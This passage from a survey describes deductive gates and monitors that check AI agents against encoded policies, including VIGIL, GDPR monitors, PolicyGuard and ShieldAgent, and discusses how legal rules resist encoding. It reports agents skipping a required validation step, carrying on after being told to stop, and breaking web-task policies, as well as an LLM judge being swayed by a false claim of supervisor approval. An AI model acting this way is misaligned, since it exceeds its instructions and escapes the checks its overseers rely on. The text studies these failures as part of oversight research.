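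The gates that Yu and colleagues compiled already return the broken rule and the sentence that rule came from, and ARc returns the rules or scenarios behind its verdict.

### Finding a conflict by hand

When a solver finds that a set of formulas cannot all be true together, it can also narrow down the cause. An *unsatisfiable core* is a part of the set that is already contradictory. The core is *minimal* if removing any one of its formulas makes the rest satisfiable. Take these four formulas about the $120 refund:

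```
1.  pay(r1)                              the agent's proposal
2.  not approved(r1)                     fact from the shop's records
3.  pay(r1) implies approved(r1)         rule for refunds over $100
4.  pay(r1) implies original_card(r1)    rule about where refunds go
```

To find a minimal core, remove each formula in turn and test the others:

| Removed | Can the others all be true? | Result |
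|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes, if the shop does not pay | Keep 1 |
| 2 | Yes, if a manager has approved the refund and it goes to the original card | Keep 2 |
| 3 | Yes, if the shop pays the original card without approval | Keep 3 |
| 4 | No, because 1 and 3 give approved(r1), which contradicts 2 | Drop 4 |

The core consists of formulas 1, 2 and 3, so the auditor can ignore the rule about cards. It also shows that the shop can resolve the conflict by leaving the refund unpaid, getting a manager's approval or changing the approval rule.

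A set of formulas can have more than one core. Suppose the records also show that the money would go to a different card. That fact contradicts formulas 1 and 4, which gives a second core. A manager's approval would then no longer be enough to make the refund acceptable. A log that stores only the first core the solver finds would leave out the problem with the card.

### A core that names the offending call

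*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses cores to find the step at which an agent broke a rule. It checks agents that work with "skills", which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools, often from outside suppliers. A language model drafts encoded rules from a skill's documentation, and the solver Z3 checks the record of the agent's calls against them.

In the main example, an agent processes dashcam video for a self-driving car to pick out moving objects. The camera moves too, so one step estimates its motion, M, and a later call, e5, uses M to correct the images. A rule requires the agent to validate M before another step uses it. The agent skips this check but does check the format of the final output, so the result looks fine even though an error in M could hide a pedestrian from the car's planning software.

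VIGIL turns the rule into one condition for each call and gives these conditions to the solver together with the recorded facts. For e5, they amount to this:

```
condition for e5:   if e5 uses an estimate x, an earlier call validated x
facts:              e5 uses M
                    no call before e5 validated M
```

The condition contradicts the facts, and the core contains only this condition. Each condition belongs to one call, so VIGIL can look up the offending call directly. In live use, it blocks e5 and reports the reason.

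An auditor who reviews a finished run needs to be more careful. If e5 and a later call both used M, either condition alone would contradict the facts, so a minimal core would include the condition for only one of the calls. The auditor would have to remove that condition and run the solver again to find the other.

Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs that they had labelled by hand, 72 with a violation and 80 without. They compared it with an LLM judge that read the whole run, and with two earlier gates, AgentSpec and Progent, that mostly judge one action at a time.

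| | Violations found, out of 72 | False alarms in 80 compliant runs |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| LLM judge (Claude Opus 4.6) | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

The choice of runs probably favoured VIGIL. Li and colleagues kept a violation in the test only if they could identify both the broken rule and the responsible calls from the log, which is the kind of violation VIGIL is built to find. The two methods performed almost equally on another collection of 629 runs, where a single call was usually enough to reveal the violation. VIGIL found 298 violations and raised 35 false alarms, while the judge found 297 and raised 34.

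In a further 216 runs with skills that companies had already released, VIGIL raised 44 alerts, of which Li and colleagues confirmed 34. Naming the call helped them work out whether the agent or its instructions were at fault. The data company Databricks instructs agents to stop if a command-line tool is missing or outdated, but one agent carried on after its version check failed, so the agent was at fault. The instructions were at fault when an agent kept resubmitting failed jobs to expensive graphics processors, because NVIDIA's skills set no limit on retries. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem.

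VIGIL's language model drafts the rules separately for each run, using the names of the actions and values that occurred in that run. If a company keeps only the skill's documentation and the log, it might get different rules when it repeats the check, so it also needs to store the rules that VIGIL used.

### One policy in three languages

An auditor may not want to rely on the company's own checking program. Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, address this by writing one policy three times. The policy covers four principles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. An agent must have consent before it processes personal data for purposes such as marketing, use data only for declared purposes, use only the data those purposes require, and not disclose a person's data after that person asks for erasure.

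The first version is a Python program that checks each of the agent's actions and blocks violations. The second is in Rego, the policy language mentioned earlier. Rego has no memory, so an auditor gives it the whole stored record as a single document and runs it with standard free software. The third uses a temporal logic with operators like "once", and MonPoly, a monitoring program by other researchers, evaluates it. For a person s, the erasure rule in this logic has two forms:

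```
as stated:    always (erasure(s) implies always not mentions(s))
as checked:   mentions(s) and once erasure(s)
```

The first form refers to the future, so a monitor could never confirm it while the agent is running. The second refers to the past and flags every event that mentions someone who has already requested erasure.

In one test dialogue, a customer claims to have consented to marketing the day before and asks to be signed up by email. The Python program counts only consent that the company's opt-in system has recorded, so it blocks the email and logs the rule, the event number, the type of data and the decision. The record that the agent works from contains only what the program allowed, so the program keeps blocked actions in a separate audit record, where a reviewer can see what the agent tried to do.

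Kahani and colleagues replayed stored records of test conversations from a shop, an airline, a clinic and a bank. They compared which rules the Python, MonPoly and Rego versions reported as broken, and at which events. The Python and MonPoly versions gave the same results on all 400 records, and the Python and Rego versions did so on all 720.

This is good evidence against programming mistakes, because a bug in the Python program would have had to appear in the other version too, which is written in a language that works quite differently. But the test covers only a limited set of conversations, whereas the LEANGUARD proof covers every possible history of events.

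As with ARc's three translations, the three versions can agree and still share a mistake, and the same researchers wrote all three. They describe their rules as one reasonable reading of the GDPR, which lawyers might dispute. The basic erasure rule also omits the law's exceptions, such as the one for data a company is legally obliged to use. A company can add these exceptions, but if it forgets, all three versions will flag a bank employee's agent for lawfully looking up a former customer.

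Kahani and colleagues got a partial outside check by giving GPT-4o mini the text of the law and transcripts of 251 violations that a separate script had identified. The model agreed with the script in 88% of cases overall but in only 71% of those about consent. The researchers attribute the gap to real ambiguity about when a company needs consent to use a customer-support channel for another purpose. An auditor can use such disagreement to find the rule that most needs a lawyer's attention, though a second language model's opinion does not settle the law.

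The three versions also share their facts, so if those facts were incomplete, all three would miss the same violations. Before any rule applies, another program has to recognise that a message contains an email address, a date of birth or another type of data. With perfect recognition, the monitor stopped every violation in 1,600 attack dialogues and raised no alarms in 400 ordinary ones. When the researchers made the recognition step miss 10% of the data types at random, up to 12% of the violations in a category got through. When it missed 50%, up to 60% did.

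### Compared with a judge's written reasons

An LLM judge can also explain its verdicts, as the one in the VIGIL test did by giving short reasons with each. These are often easier to read than a derivation, and they can include requirements that nobody encoded. In the LEANGUARD test, for example, the judge mentioned a requirement about transfers to human staff that was missing from the encoded rules.

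An AI judge's answers are weaker evidence than a reasoner's verdicts. Unlike a reasoner, the judge may answer differently when an auditor reruns it, and the provider may have withdrawn the model by the time of the audit. Storing the judge's original answer does not help anyone test whether it was right.

An auditor can check a derivation line by line or with a different program. No program can check this way whether a judge's verdict follows from its reasons, because the reasons are ordinary prose and may leave out whatever decided the verdict. If a second judge disagrees with the first, somebody still has to read the policy and decide.

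Logical records are especially useful for what-if questions. A customer might ask whether the shop would have paid a refund of $100. The auditor changes the amount, reruns the rules and finds that no approval is needed. Only the amount changed, so it must have made the difference. An auditor can ask a judge the same question, but its verdict could change by chance or because of the new wording, so one more run would prove little.

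All this assumes that the reader understands the record. A core that lists "condition for e5" means little to someone who has never seen the encoded rules. Li et al. and Kahani et al. measured how well their systems detect violations, but did not test their records on auditors or the people affected.

Mowbray, Chung and Greenleaf (2022), in *Explainable AI (XAI) in Rules as Code (RaC)*, point out that a rule-based system avoids the opacity of neural networks but is not automatically explainable. In their view, the rules should be in a language close to ordinary English and follow the structure of the law as closely as possible. The program should build its explanations from the rules themselves and link them to the legal text. If programmers write the explanations separately, they can become outdated when the rules change.

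Mowbray and colleagues also want experts who did not write the code to be able to trace each encoded rule to its source. An expert who does this could notice the missing exceptions to erasure, which replaying the three versions could not reveal. Defeasible logic makes this easier because it keeps a rule and its exception separate, so each can link to its own clause.

### What European law requires

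Some companies will have to keep records and explain decisions whether or not they use a reasoner. Three provisions of EU law are especially relevant. Two are in the 2024 AI Act, which sets stricter requirements for "high-risk" systems.

| Provision | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
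| AI Act, Article 86 | People significantly affected by a decision based on most of the listed high-risk uses can ask for an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, but see below |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Limits fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects; where the law allows them, people can usually ask for human review and contest the result | May 2018 |

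Article 12 was due to apply in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, along with most other requirements for high-risk systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

The date for Article 86 is less clear in practice. The regulation did not specifically postpone it, so it falls under the AI Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so the right to an explanation may have little effect before then. The amended act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when those rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

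Article 22 of the GDPR does not explicitly require an explanation, but Mowbray and colleagues argue that people can hardly contest a decision that nobody can explain. The European Commission has proposed changes to this article, but a draft from the EU's member governments appeared to drop those changes, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights group EDRi. After the AI Act changes took effect in late July 2026, the law firm White & Case reported in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the other proposals in the package were not yet law.

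A record with facts, rules and source clauses would help a company meet all three provisions. But a gate's record may not contain the explanation a person wants. Suppose a bank's agent proposes to turn down a loan application, and the gate allows this because no rule forbids it. The derivation shows why the bank was permitted to refuse the loan, but the applicant wants to know why the agent proposed refusing it. The derivation can show that if the encoded rules themselves determine who gets a loan, but not if a language model weighed up the application.

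### A correct proof of a wrong verdict

A proof shows only that the verdict follows from the facts and the encoded rules. Li and colleagues describe two kinds of mistake in VIGIL's results, and both occurred outside that inference.

In one run, an agent had to check that an archive was intact before deleting the original file. It ran a script called secure_archive.py, which created an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the original. Both actions happened inside the script, so the log contained only the command that started it. VIGIL found no violation, which was correct for the facts it was given. It treats anything missing from the log as not having happened, so an auditor also needs evidence that the log is complete.

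In another run, the written policy restricted bulk calendar changes, but the language model left out the word "bulk" when it drafted the rule, so VIGIL raised an alarm when the agent moved a single appointment. The core correctly identified the call and the encoded rule, but an auditor could see that the alarm was false only by comparing the rule with its source clause.

A rule can also be unfair even if it is encoded correctly and the facts are true. For example, a lender might refuse anyone who has moved house in the past year. Each refused applicant would get a short, valid derivation, but none of these would show whether moving house is related to repaying a loan, or whether the rule mainly excludes young people who rent. Stored records can help if they cover many applicants. An auditor could replay a year's applications with and without the rule and compare who is refused, if the auditor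 can link the records to data such as age. Someone would then have to decide whether the difference is justified, because the lender's encoded rules cannot determine that.

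## Do two people encode the same rule in the same way?

Kahani and colleagues wrote all three versions of their GDPR policy themselves. People who encode a text independently often choose different terms and rules, and sometimes disagree about what the text means. An auditor who compares an encoded rule with its source clause therefore also needs to check whether the clause allows another reading.

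### Vehicles in the park

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the legal philosopher Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases, a feature lawyers call *open texture*. He also argued that logic cannot settle how to classify these cases, so somebody has to decide them.

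Hart also described a judge who overlooks this, and the judge's mistake is easy to write as an encoded rule. The judge thinks of a standard vehicle, picks out three of its features and treats them as a definition:

```
vehicle(x)  if and only if  used_on_land(x) and carries_person(x)
                            and self_propelled(x)
```

Under this definition, the rule bans electric toy cars from the park but allows bicycles and aeroplanes. A reasoner would derive these verdicts with the same certainty as the ban on cars.

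Another legal philosopher, Lon Fuller, doubted that even the core is settled. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), he replied to Hart with the case of a working military truck that a group of patriots wants to mount on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller argued that nobody can tell whether the rule applies to it without knowing the rule's purpose. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, points out that this attacks Hart's core, since the two men largely agreed about the penumbra. A simple ban on vehicles will nearly always give the right verdict, because few people bring memorials to a park, but an encoder cannot assume that plain wording makes a rule safe to encode.

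### Other reasons why readings differ

Readers can also disagree because of a sentence's grammar. Suppose a shop's manual states, "No refunds unless the item is faulty":

```
reading 1:   not faulty  implies  refuse
reading 2:   not faulty  implies  refuse,   and   faulty  implies  not refuse
```

Both readings refuse a refund for a working item, but only the second promises one for a faulty item. The legal scholar Layman Allen raised this problem about the word "unless" in an American patent statute. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) mentions a two-sentence provision whose grammar allowed 48 readings. Once the encoder chooses a reading, this kind of ambiguity is gone for all future cases.

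A word can also depend on a definition elsewhere that the sentence doesn't mention. American tax law and bankruptcy law define "dependents" differently, so an encoder who finds the wrong definition will get the wrong rule. The encoder can fix this by looking up the right definition.

Drafters often use vague terms such as "reasonable" and "in good faith" on purpose, either so that a judge or official can weigh the circumstances of each case or because the negotiators could not agree on anything more precise. An encoder who replaces "reasonable" with a number makes a decision that the drafter left to someone else.

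Open texture remains even when a rule's grammar is clear, its definitions are available and its drafter wanted to leave nothing to judgement. For example, someone who wrote a park rule in 1958 could not have said whether it covered delivery robots.

### Three coders and the Copyright Act

In late 2020, Witt, Huggins, Governatori and Buckley measured how similarly three research assistants with legal training encoded the same law. The assistants, who already worked together, encoded parts of the Australian Copyright Act in defeasible deontic logic. In the first week, they worked on four exceptions to copyright, such as the one for research or study, and could not talk to each other. At the start of the second week, they met for two hours and agreed on key terms, then encoded other sections of the act, again independently.

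The researchers calculated a similarity score for each pair of coders:

```
similarity  =  number of terms both coders used
               ÷  average number of terms per coder
```

If one coder defines 40 terms, another defines 60, and 5 are the same, the similarity is 5 divided by the average of 50, or 10%. The researchers scored rules in the same way. They repeated the comparison after tidying the files by hand, which included standardising capital letters and tenses, removing words like "the", and repairing rules that would not run.

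| Average similarity | Week 1 | Week 2, with agreed terms |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Terms, after tidying | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after tidying | 16.85% | 38.72% |

Tidying alone raised the first figure from 4.27% to 39.62%, so much of the initial disagreement was only about how to write the terms. Rules remained much less similar than terms, even after the meeting and the tidying. The experiment used three coders and different sections each week, so it cannot show how large the effect of an agreed vocabulary would be elsewhere.

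### More similar is not more correct

Some of the differences were harmless. For a rule about renting out recordings of literary works, one coder excluded computer programs with a "not" inside the rule, while another wrote separate rules and ranked the exception above the general one. Both versions are technically valid, although they share little text.

Another difference did matter legally. One coder treated "research or study" as a single term, while another split it into several. An Australian court has considered separately whether an activity was research and whether it was study, so the split version fits the case law better. If all three coders had used the single term, their encodings would have been more similar but would have fit the case law less well.

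The blog post *ICAIL 2021*, about the AI and law conference where Witt presented the results, criticises the experiment's design. Its author is not surprised that coders used more similar terms after agreeing on terms, and suspects that this agreement also explains some of the increase for rules. A more serious objection is that the experiment did not control for interpretation. Two encodings may differ because the coders understood the act differently, or because they wrote different code for the same interpretation, and the similarity score does not distinguish these cases. The author would have given the coders a chosen interpretation, described how the finished rules should behave, and tested each encoding against that description.

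Witt and colleagues argued that they could not establish the correct meaning because only the courts can do so. The blogger replies that people often apply laws before any court has interpreted them, and that courts are needed only when people disagree. To test an encoding, everyone needs to know which interpretation was chosen, but that interpretation does not have to be one that would survive in court.

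The criticism of the percentages is convincing. A better measure would be how often two encodings give different verdicts on the same cases. A solver could search for such cases, as in the tests that Anand and colleagues built from manuals. But the example of "research or study" shows that at least some of the coders' differences were about the law itself.

### Right answers from selected coders

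In *Explainability by design*, Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025) tested how encodings behave. They taught defeasible deontic logic to 30 people, most of them lawyers, and kept the 14 who encoded a trial text correctly. These 14 encoded seven passages of Italian law, and a reasoner applied their encodings to written scenarios. Encoding took about four seconds per character, or two hours per page. On average, 6% of the scenarios contained errors, and the researchers concluded that legal coding is reliable.

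The error rate comes from coders who had passed a test and who corrected each other as they worked. Cristani and colleagues acknowledge that the rate would be higher if different people had encoded the laws and the scenarios. They also did not measure how often the coders agreed.

Two of their scenarios suggest that agreement depends on the case. In one, Celeste, a customer, agrees by phone to buy a set of knives if she can test them first, and every coder classified the agreement as a sale. In the other, Mario poisons his brother Alberto with arsenic after years of mistreatment. Italian law punishes homicide with at least 21 years in prison, or with life if the killer used poison or planned the crime. One coder argued that the mistreatment amounted to provocation, which would probably offset the use of poison but not the planning, but others disagreed. People can therefore encode a law the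 same way and still disagree about whether the facts fall under it.

### Confident students, faulty tools

Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, asked 15 teams to turn part of the US Bankruptcy Code into an online advice tool. Nine teams consisted only of computer science students, and six paired a computer science student with a law student. Under that part of the Code, bankruptcy does not cancel debts from fraud, debts for child support and similar family obligations, or student loans, except student loans whose repayment would cause "undue hardship".

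A correct tool has to check each type of debt separately. Courts do not dispute this, but only two of the 15 tools did it, one from the six mixed teams and one from the nine other teams. Some of the others stopped asking questions once a user reported owing child support, so the user never learned about relief from student loans. Several teams thought that people could escape debts from fraud by enrolling in college.

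None of the nine computer science teams noticed that "undue hardship" is ambiguous. Six of their tools left the phrase for the user to interpret, two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one omitted the exception. The law students noticed the ambiguity, but they thought software needed sharp boundaries, and five of the six mixed teams made the test for undue hardship harsher than it is in court. Many of the law students replaced "minimal standard of living", a phrase from the test that most US courts apply, with the federal poverty line. Courts have cancelled the loans of people above that line, and they allow debtors small comforts such as keeping a pet.

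The students then said how they would be willing to use their tools:

| Would allow the tool to | Computer science students | Law students |
|---|---|---|
| Advise the public on a website | 16 of 19 (84%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Decide court cases | 15 of 19 (79%) | 0 of 6 |

Two computer science students had discussed the law at length with their partners, and both refused to let their tools decide cases. One of them had helped build the only correct tool from a mixed team. The teams were inexperienced and took about three hours on average, so Escher and colleagues warn against applying the results to large companies with long development schedules. The study is still good evidence that an encoder's confidence is a poor indicator of whether the encoding is right.

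### Robodebt

Encoders can also agree on a wrong rule. Australia's Robodebt scheme, a government program that began in 2015, compared the income people had reported while on benefits with tax records and demanded money back when the two did not match. It applied one wrong rule to hundreds of thousands of debts, although it was not a deductive reasoner checking an AI system.

Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but employers often reported only a total for a longer period. Services Australia, the benefits agency, acknowledges that it used averages to calculate debts when it found unexplained differences. The program divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights.

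Suppose a student has a casual job all year but gets shifts in only 13 of the 26 fortnights, earning A$2,000 in each. She claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. For simplicity, suppose the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$200. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight.

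| | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | A$0 | A$400 |
| Benefit due | A$600 | A$200 |
| Debt after 13 fortnights | **A$0** | **A$5,200** |

She received exactly what she was entitled to, but the program calculates that she owes A$5,200. Peter Whiteford, an expert who analysed the scheme for the public inquiry, explained on Austaxpolicy that averaging assumes steady earnings throughout the year. Steady earnings are especially unlikely for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

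Whiteford warned about the error in 2017, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*. The government continued to raise debts by averaging income until November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that averaging, as the scheme used it, was inaccurate and unlawful. By June 2026, when a court approved another settlement, the scheme had cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

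Two programmers who had independently encoded Robodebt's averaging rule would have agreed on every debt, but someone would still have needed to compare the rule with the law. Legal advice also helps only if developers follow it. Escher and colleagues cite research suggesting that Robodebt's developers could have used standards from lawyers and officials but prioritized saving money.

A comparison with payslips would have exposed the error in the student's case. Researchers rarely run such checks, according to *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026). The earlier studies it reviews compared encodings with the government's own software, a calculator, other encodings or a single official result. Comparing a second encoding with Robodebt's own software could have confirmed the false debts if both contained the same error. Independent records of real outcomes avoid this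 problem, and they can also help test a disputed reading of a rule.

### Handling disputed meaning

*Rules as Code* is a movement to publish or use laws in a form that computers can run. Its supporters and critics have suggested several ways to deal with disputed meaning, and these also apply to company manuals.

One suggestion is to start small and encode only the settled parts. Soni and Adithya (2025), in *On Rules as Code, Legislative Drafting, and Discretion*, interviewed Matthew Waddington, who leads a project on computer-readable legislation in Jersey and favours an incremental approach. Encoding only the settled parts limits the damage from disputed terms, but someone still has to recognise which parts are settled, and most of Escher's teams failed on a part that the courts do not dispute.

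Encoders can also record the reading they chose. Burdon and colleagues report on three legally trained coders who encoded an Australian law on the design and sale of financial products, along with the regulator's guidance. The coders needed different approaches for different problems, such as looking for a technical solution, keeping the law consistent or serving the policy's purpose. Burdon and colleagues criticise earlier projects for adopting a literal reading without considering alternatives. A record for the park might look like this:

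```
clause:    "No vehicles in the park."
reading:   motor vehicles only, because the rule protects people on foot
tests:     car -> refuse      bicycle -> allow      toy car -> allow
```

A lawyer can review this record without reading code, which is an advantage. *Catala* (2021) presents a programming language for law, designed so that lawyers can follow it, and describes a small user study. After a two-hour course, seven lawyers felt able to certify that a piece of code matched the law. Only two of them spotted an error that the researchers had planted, so the other five would have certified faulty code. The researchers still found the result encouraging, and the lawyers were French and unfamiliar with the American tax law in the test.

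If two readings are both plausible, a company can encode both. Most US courts apply a strict three-part test for "undue hardship", while those in two of the federal circuits weigh all the circumstances, so a tool could choose the encoding according to where the debtor lives. If nobody knows which reading will prevail, a gate can run both and ask a person when they disagree:

| Case | Motor vehicles only | Anything with wheels | Gate |
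|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Bicycle | Allow | Refuse | Ask a person |
| Person on foot | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Truck as a war memorial | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Comparing rival encodings reveals only the disagreements that somebody thought of in advance. In the last row, both encodings refuse Fuller's truck, so nobody gets to consider whether to allow it as a memorial.

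Coders can also leave hard terms for a person to decide. In the copyright experiment, they marked such terms with an asterisk and a note to consult the case law. But the person needs to be able to answer. Six tools left "undue hardship" to the user, so people who had come for legal advice had to answer a difficult legal question themselves. A company could have a trained employee decide and store the answer with the reasons, but every such term takes staff time.

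Finally, lawmakers can draft a law and its code together. Someone who has to encode "unless" while the text is still a draft can ask what it means and get the wording changed. This cannot remove open texture, and Witt and colleagues warn that it may push drafters towards rigid categories. Companies are also tempted to make their rules more rigid, since they can rewrite their manuals whenever they like. A shop that accepts returns "within a reasonable time" could change this to 30 days, which is easy to encode. A customer who comes in on day 31 because she was in hospital would then be refused a refund that a sensible employee would have given her.

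## How far does the method reach in open-ended work?

Customer-service agents have a few dozen tools and a manual that mentions most of what people ask for. A 30-day limit on returns may be harsh on a customer who was in hospital, but it does cover her case. An assistant for office staff can get requests that nobody foresaw, which its rules may not cover.

Suppose a consulting firm gives its staff an assistant that books travel, writes emails and runs code, and a deductive reasoner checks each action against the firm's rules before the assistant can take it. During an airline strike, the assistant proposes a cabin on an overnight ferry. The firm's manual covers only flights, trains and hotels, so no rule applies to the ferry.

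The assistant then drafts an email to a supplier who is late with a delivery. The manual forbids threats, but the firm's records contain only the address and time of each message. No trusted record shows whether the email contains a threat, which is the fact needed to apply the rule.

Later the assistant runs a script that removes duplicate entries from a shared customer list. The billing department had entered some customers twice so that it could invoice their branches separately. The next month, those branches get no invoices. The rules permitted both the command and the use of the file, but nobody who wrote them had modelled this effect.

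The firm can add a rule to cover ferries. More rules would not help with the email, because the reasoner takes the tone as an input and cannot derive it. The firm could try the script on a copy of the list first, but checking only the list would not reveal the missing invoices.

### Allowing or refusing what no rule mentions

When no rule covers a proposal, the reasoner derives nothing and the default decides:

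| Proposal | Allow by default | Deny by default |
|---|---|---|
| A cabin on a regular ferry | The employee reaches the client | The employee misses the meeting |
| A seat in a stranger's motorboat | The firm pays for a dangerous crossing | The employee looks for something safer |

Neither default gets both cases right. The gate could pass uncovered cases to a person, which works if they are rare. Refusing every uncovered case can stop most of the useful work, as LEANGUARD's results with read-only agents showed.

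Broad permits weaken default denial, as they did in LEANGUARD, and a permit to run Python scripts is especially broad. It lets a script delete files, send messages and, if it can reach a payment site, pay for the motorboat. The firm would also have to restrict what scripts can reach, for example by running them without a network connection.

### What the airline's rules depend on

Missing facts are a problem even in customer service. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, divided the τ²-bench airline policy into 43 requirements and asked which of them a gate could check from a command's arguments alone. They found that 29 of the 43, or 67.4%, need something more. Under their most cautious recount, the figure is 60.5%. Their labels divide the requirements like this:

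| What the check needs | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only the command | 14 | A booking has at most five passengers |
| The result of an earlier lookup | 10 | Nobody can change the flights on a basic economy booking |
| The conversation | 15 | The agent offers compensation only if the customer asks for it |
| A lookup and the conversation | 4 | The customer's insurance covers the reason for cancelling |

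As with the share sale that needed a manager's approval, the same booking command can be right in one conversation and wrong in another, so a gate that sees only the command must sometimes err. Kang and colleagues calculate the cost. If p is the probability that a command complies, given everything that came before it, then a guard that has to estimate p from the command alone has an additional average squared error of

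```
E[ Var( p(history, command) | command ) ]
```

If only half of all identical booking commands follow a "yes", p is equally likely to be 1 or 0, and the additional error is 0.25, the same as for a guard that always answers "50%".

The method can check the ten requirements that depend on lookups if it has a record of earlier events or direct access to the company's database. The gates built by Reddy et al. and Sankar et al. already work this way. Some of the 15 conversation requirements don't require understanding language either, because an event log can show whether the agent made only one tool call per turn and whether it sent the prescribed sentence when transferring a customer.

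A company can make other requirements checkable from records by changing how customers communicate. LEANGUARD's confirmation screen records consent, and a menu could record the reason for a cancellation, although a customer could still pick a false one. The remaining requirements, such as the bans on giving subjective recommendations and on adding bags the customer did not ask for, can't be checked without interpreting the conversation.

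PolicyGuard leaves all the checking to an LLM judge. Before each command that changes data, the judge reads the policy, a checklist for the tool and the full conversation, then allows the command or explains what is missing. This raised the share of airline tasks solved in all four attempts from 46% to 58% for GPT-5.4, from 72% to 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 48% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With PolicyGuard, all three agents got every attempt right on the 24 tasks that call for a refusal, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini did no better than without it on the 26 tasks that require a change.

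When Kang and colleagues hid the conversation from a version of the judge without the checklist, GPT-5.4's success rate on tasks that require a change fell from 26% to zero.

A judge that reads the conversation can also be misled by lies. When the researchers added a false claim that a supervisor had approved the request, the share of refusal tasks that GPT-5.4 got right in all four attempts fell from 100% to 87.5%. LEANGUARD would ignore such a claim. PolicyGuard also doesn't check what the agent says, so an agent could promise a refund without issuing one.

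### When a model supplies the facts

A language model or a trained classifier can also supply only the facts, from which a reasoner derives the verdict, as in Winston and colleagues' airline gate. Searching messages for listed words is a cruder option, which Kang and colleagues criticise because a customer can say the same thing in other words.

The consulting firm might encode its ban on threats like this:

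```
refuse(E)  if  threatening(E) and serious(E) and aimed_at_recipient(E)
```

The last two conditions exclude jokes and quotations. Suppose a classifier supplies all three facts, each is right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent. The chance that all three are right is

```
0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857
```

The reasoner makes no mistakes, yet it works from at least one false fact in 14.3% of cases. Whether a false fact changes the verdict depends on the rule. For comparison, here is the same rule with "or" in place of "and":

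| Email | Error | Rule with "and" | Rule with "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious threat, where all three facts are true | False approval | 14.3% | 1 in 8,000 |
| A harmless email, where none is true | False refusal | 1 in 8,000 | 14.3% |

If the assistant writes 990 harmless emails and 10 serious threats in a month, the "and" rule lets one or two threats through, while the "or" rule stops about 141 harmless emails. For a joke, where only "serious" is false, the "and" rule gives a false refusal in 4.5% of cases (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05).

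The errors are probably not independent, because a model that misreads an email's tone may get all three facts wrong together. The chance that all three are right is 95% if the errors always coincide and 85% if they never do, so the 86% that comes from assuming independence is close to the worst case. But the 95% accuracy on each fact applies only to emails like those in the classifier's test, and someone sending a threat can keep rewording it until the classifier misses it.

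### Rules with weights

Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, combine logic with probability in a guard for agents that use websites. GPT-4o extracts rules from policy documents and writes them in temporal logic. When the agent proposes an action, language models, content-moderation services and other tools decide whether each relevant condition is true or false, and a program checks the rules. A broken rule does not automatically block the action. Each rule has a weight, learned from examples labelled safe or unsafe, and the guard compares two possibilities:

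```
P(act)      =  exp(total weight of rules satisfied if the agent acts) / Z
P(not act)  =  exp(total weight of rules satisfied if it does not) / Z

allow if  P(act) - P(not act) ≥ ε
```

Z makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the operator chooses the threshold ε. Suppose the assistant's email is threatening, and the firm also has a rule with weight 0.5 that staff must answer suppliers the same day. Sending the email breaks the ban on threats, and holding it back breaks the rule about answering. With ε set to 0, the verdict depends on the weight of the ban:

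| Weight of the ban on threats | P(send) | P(not send) | Difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.18 | 0.82 | -0.64 | Refuse |
| 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.43 | +0.15 | Allow |

Chen and colleagues weight the extracted rules because some are inaccurate and some matter less than others, so enforcing all of them absolutely would cause many false refusals. Their tests partly support this. When GPT-4o checked each rule separately and flagged a run for any apparent violation, it wrongly flagged 15% to 18% of safe runs, compared with 4% to 6% for ShieldAgent. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the weights may not explain the whole gap. ShieldAgent's verdicts were right in 90% to 92% of cases, and it identified 90.1% of the broken rules.

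Using weights means losing the guarantee. In the second row of the table, the program correctly determines that the email breaks the ban, but the email is sent anyway. Weights also don't solve the problem of unreliable facts, because each condition is marked true or false before the weighing starts.

In live use on the code-hosting site GitLab, ShieldAgent raised the share of completed tasks that complied with the policy from 22.8% to 50.7%, but nearly half still broke a rule. A firm could use weights for its vaguer rules and keep an ordinary gate for the rules it never wants broken.

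### Evaluators that disagree

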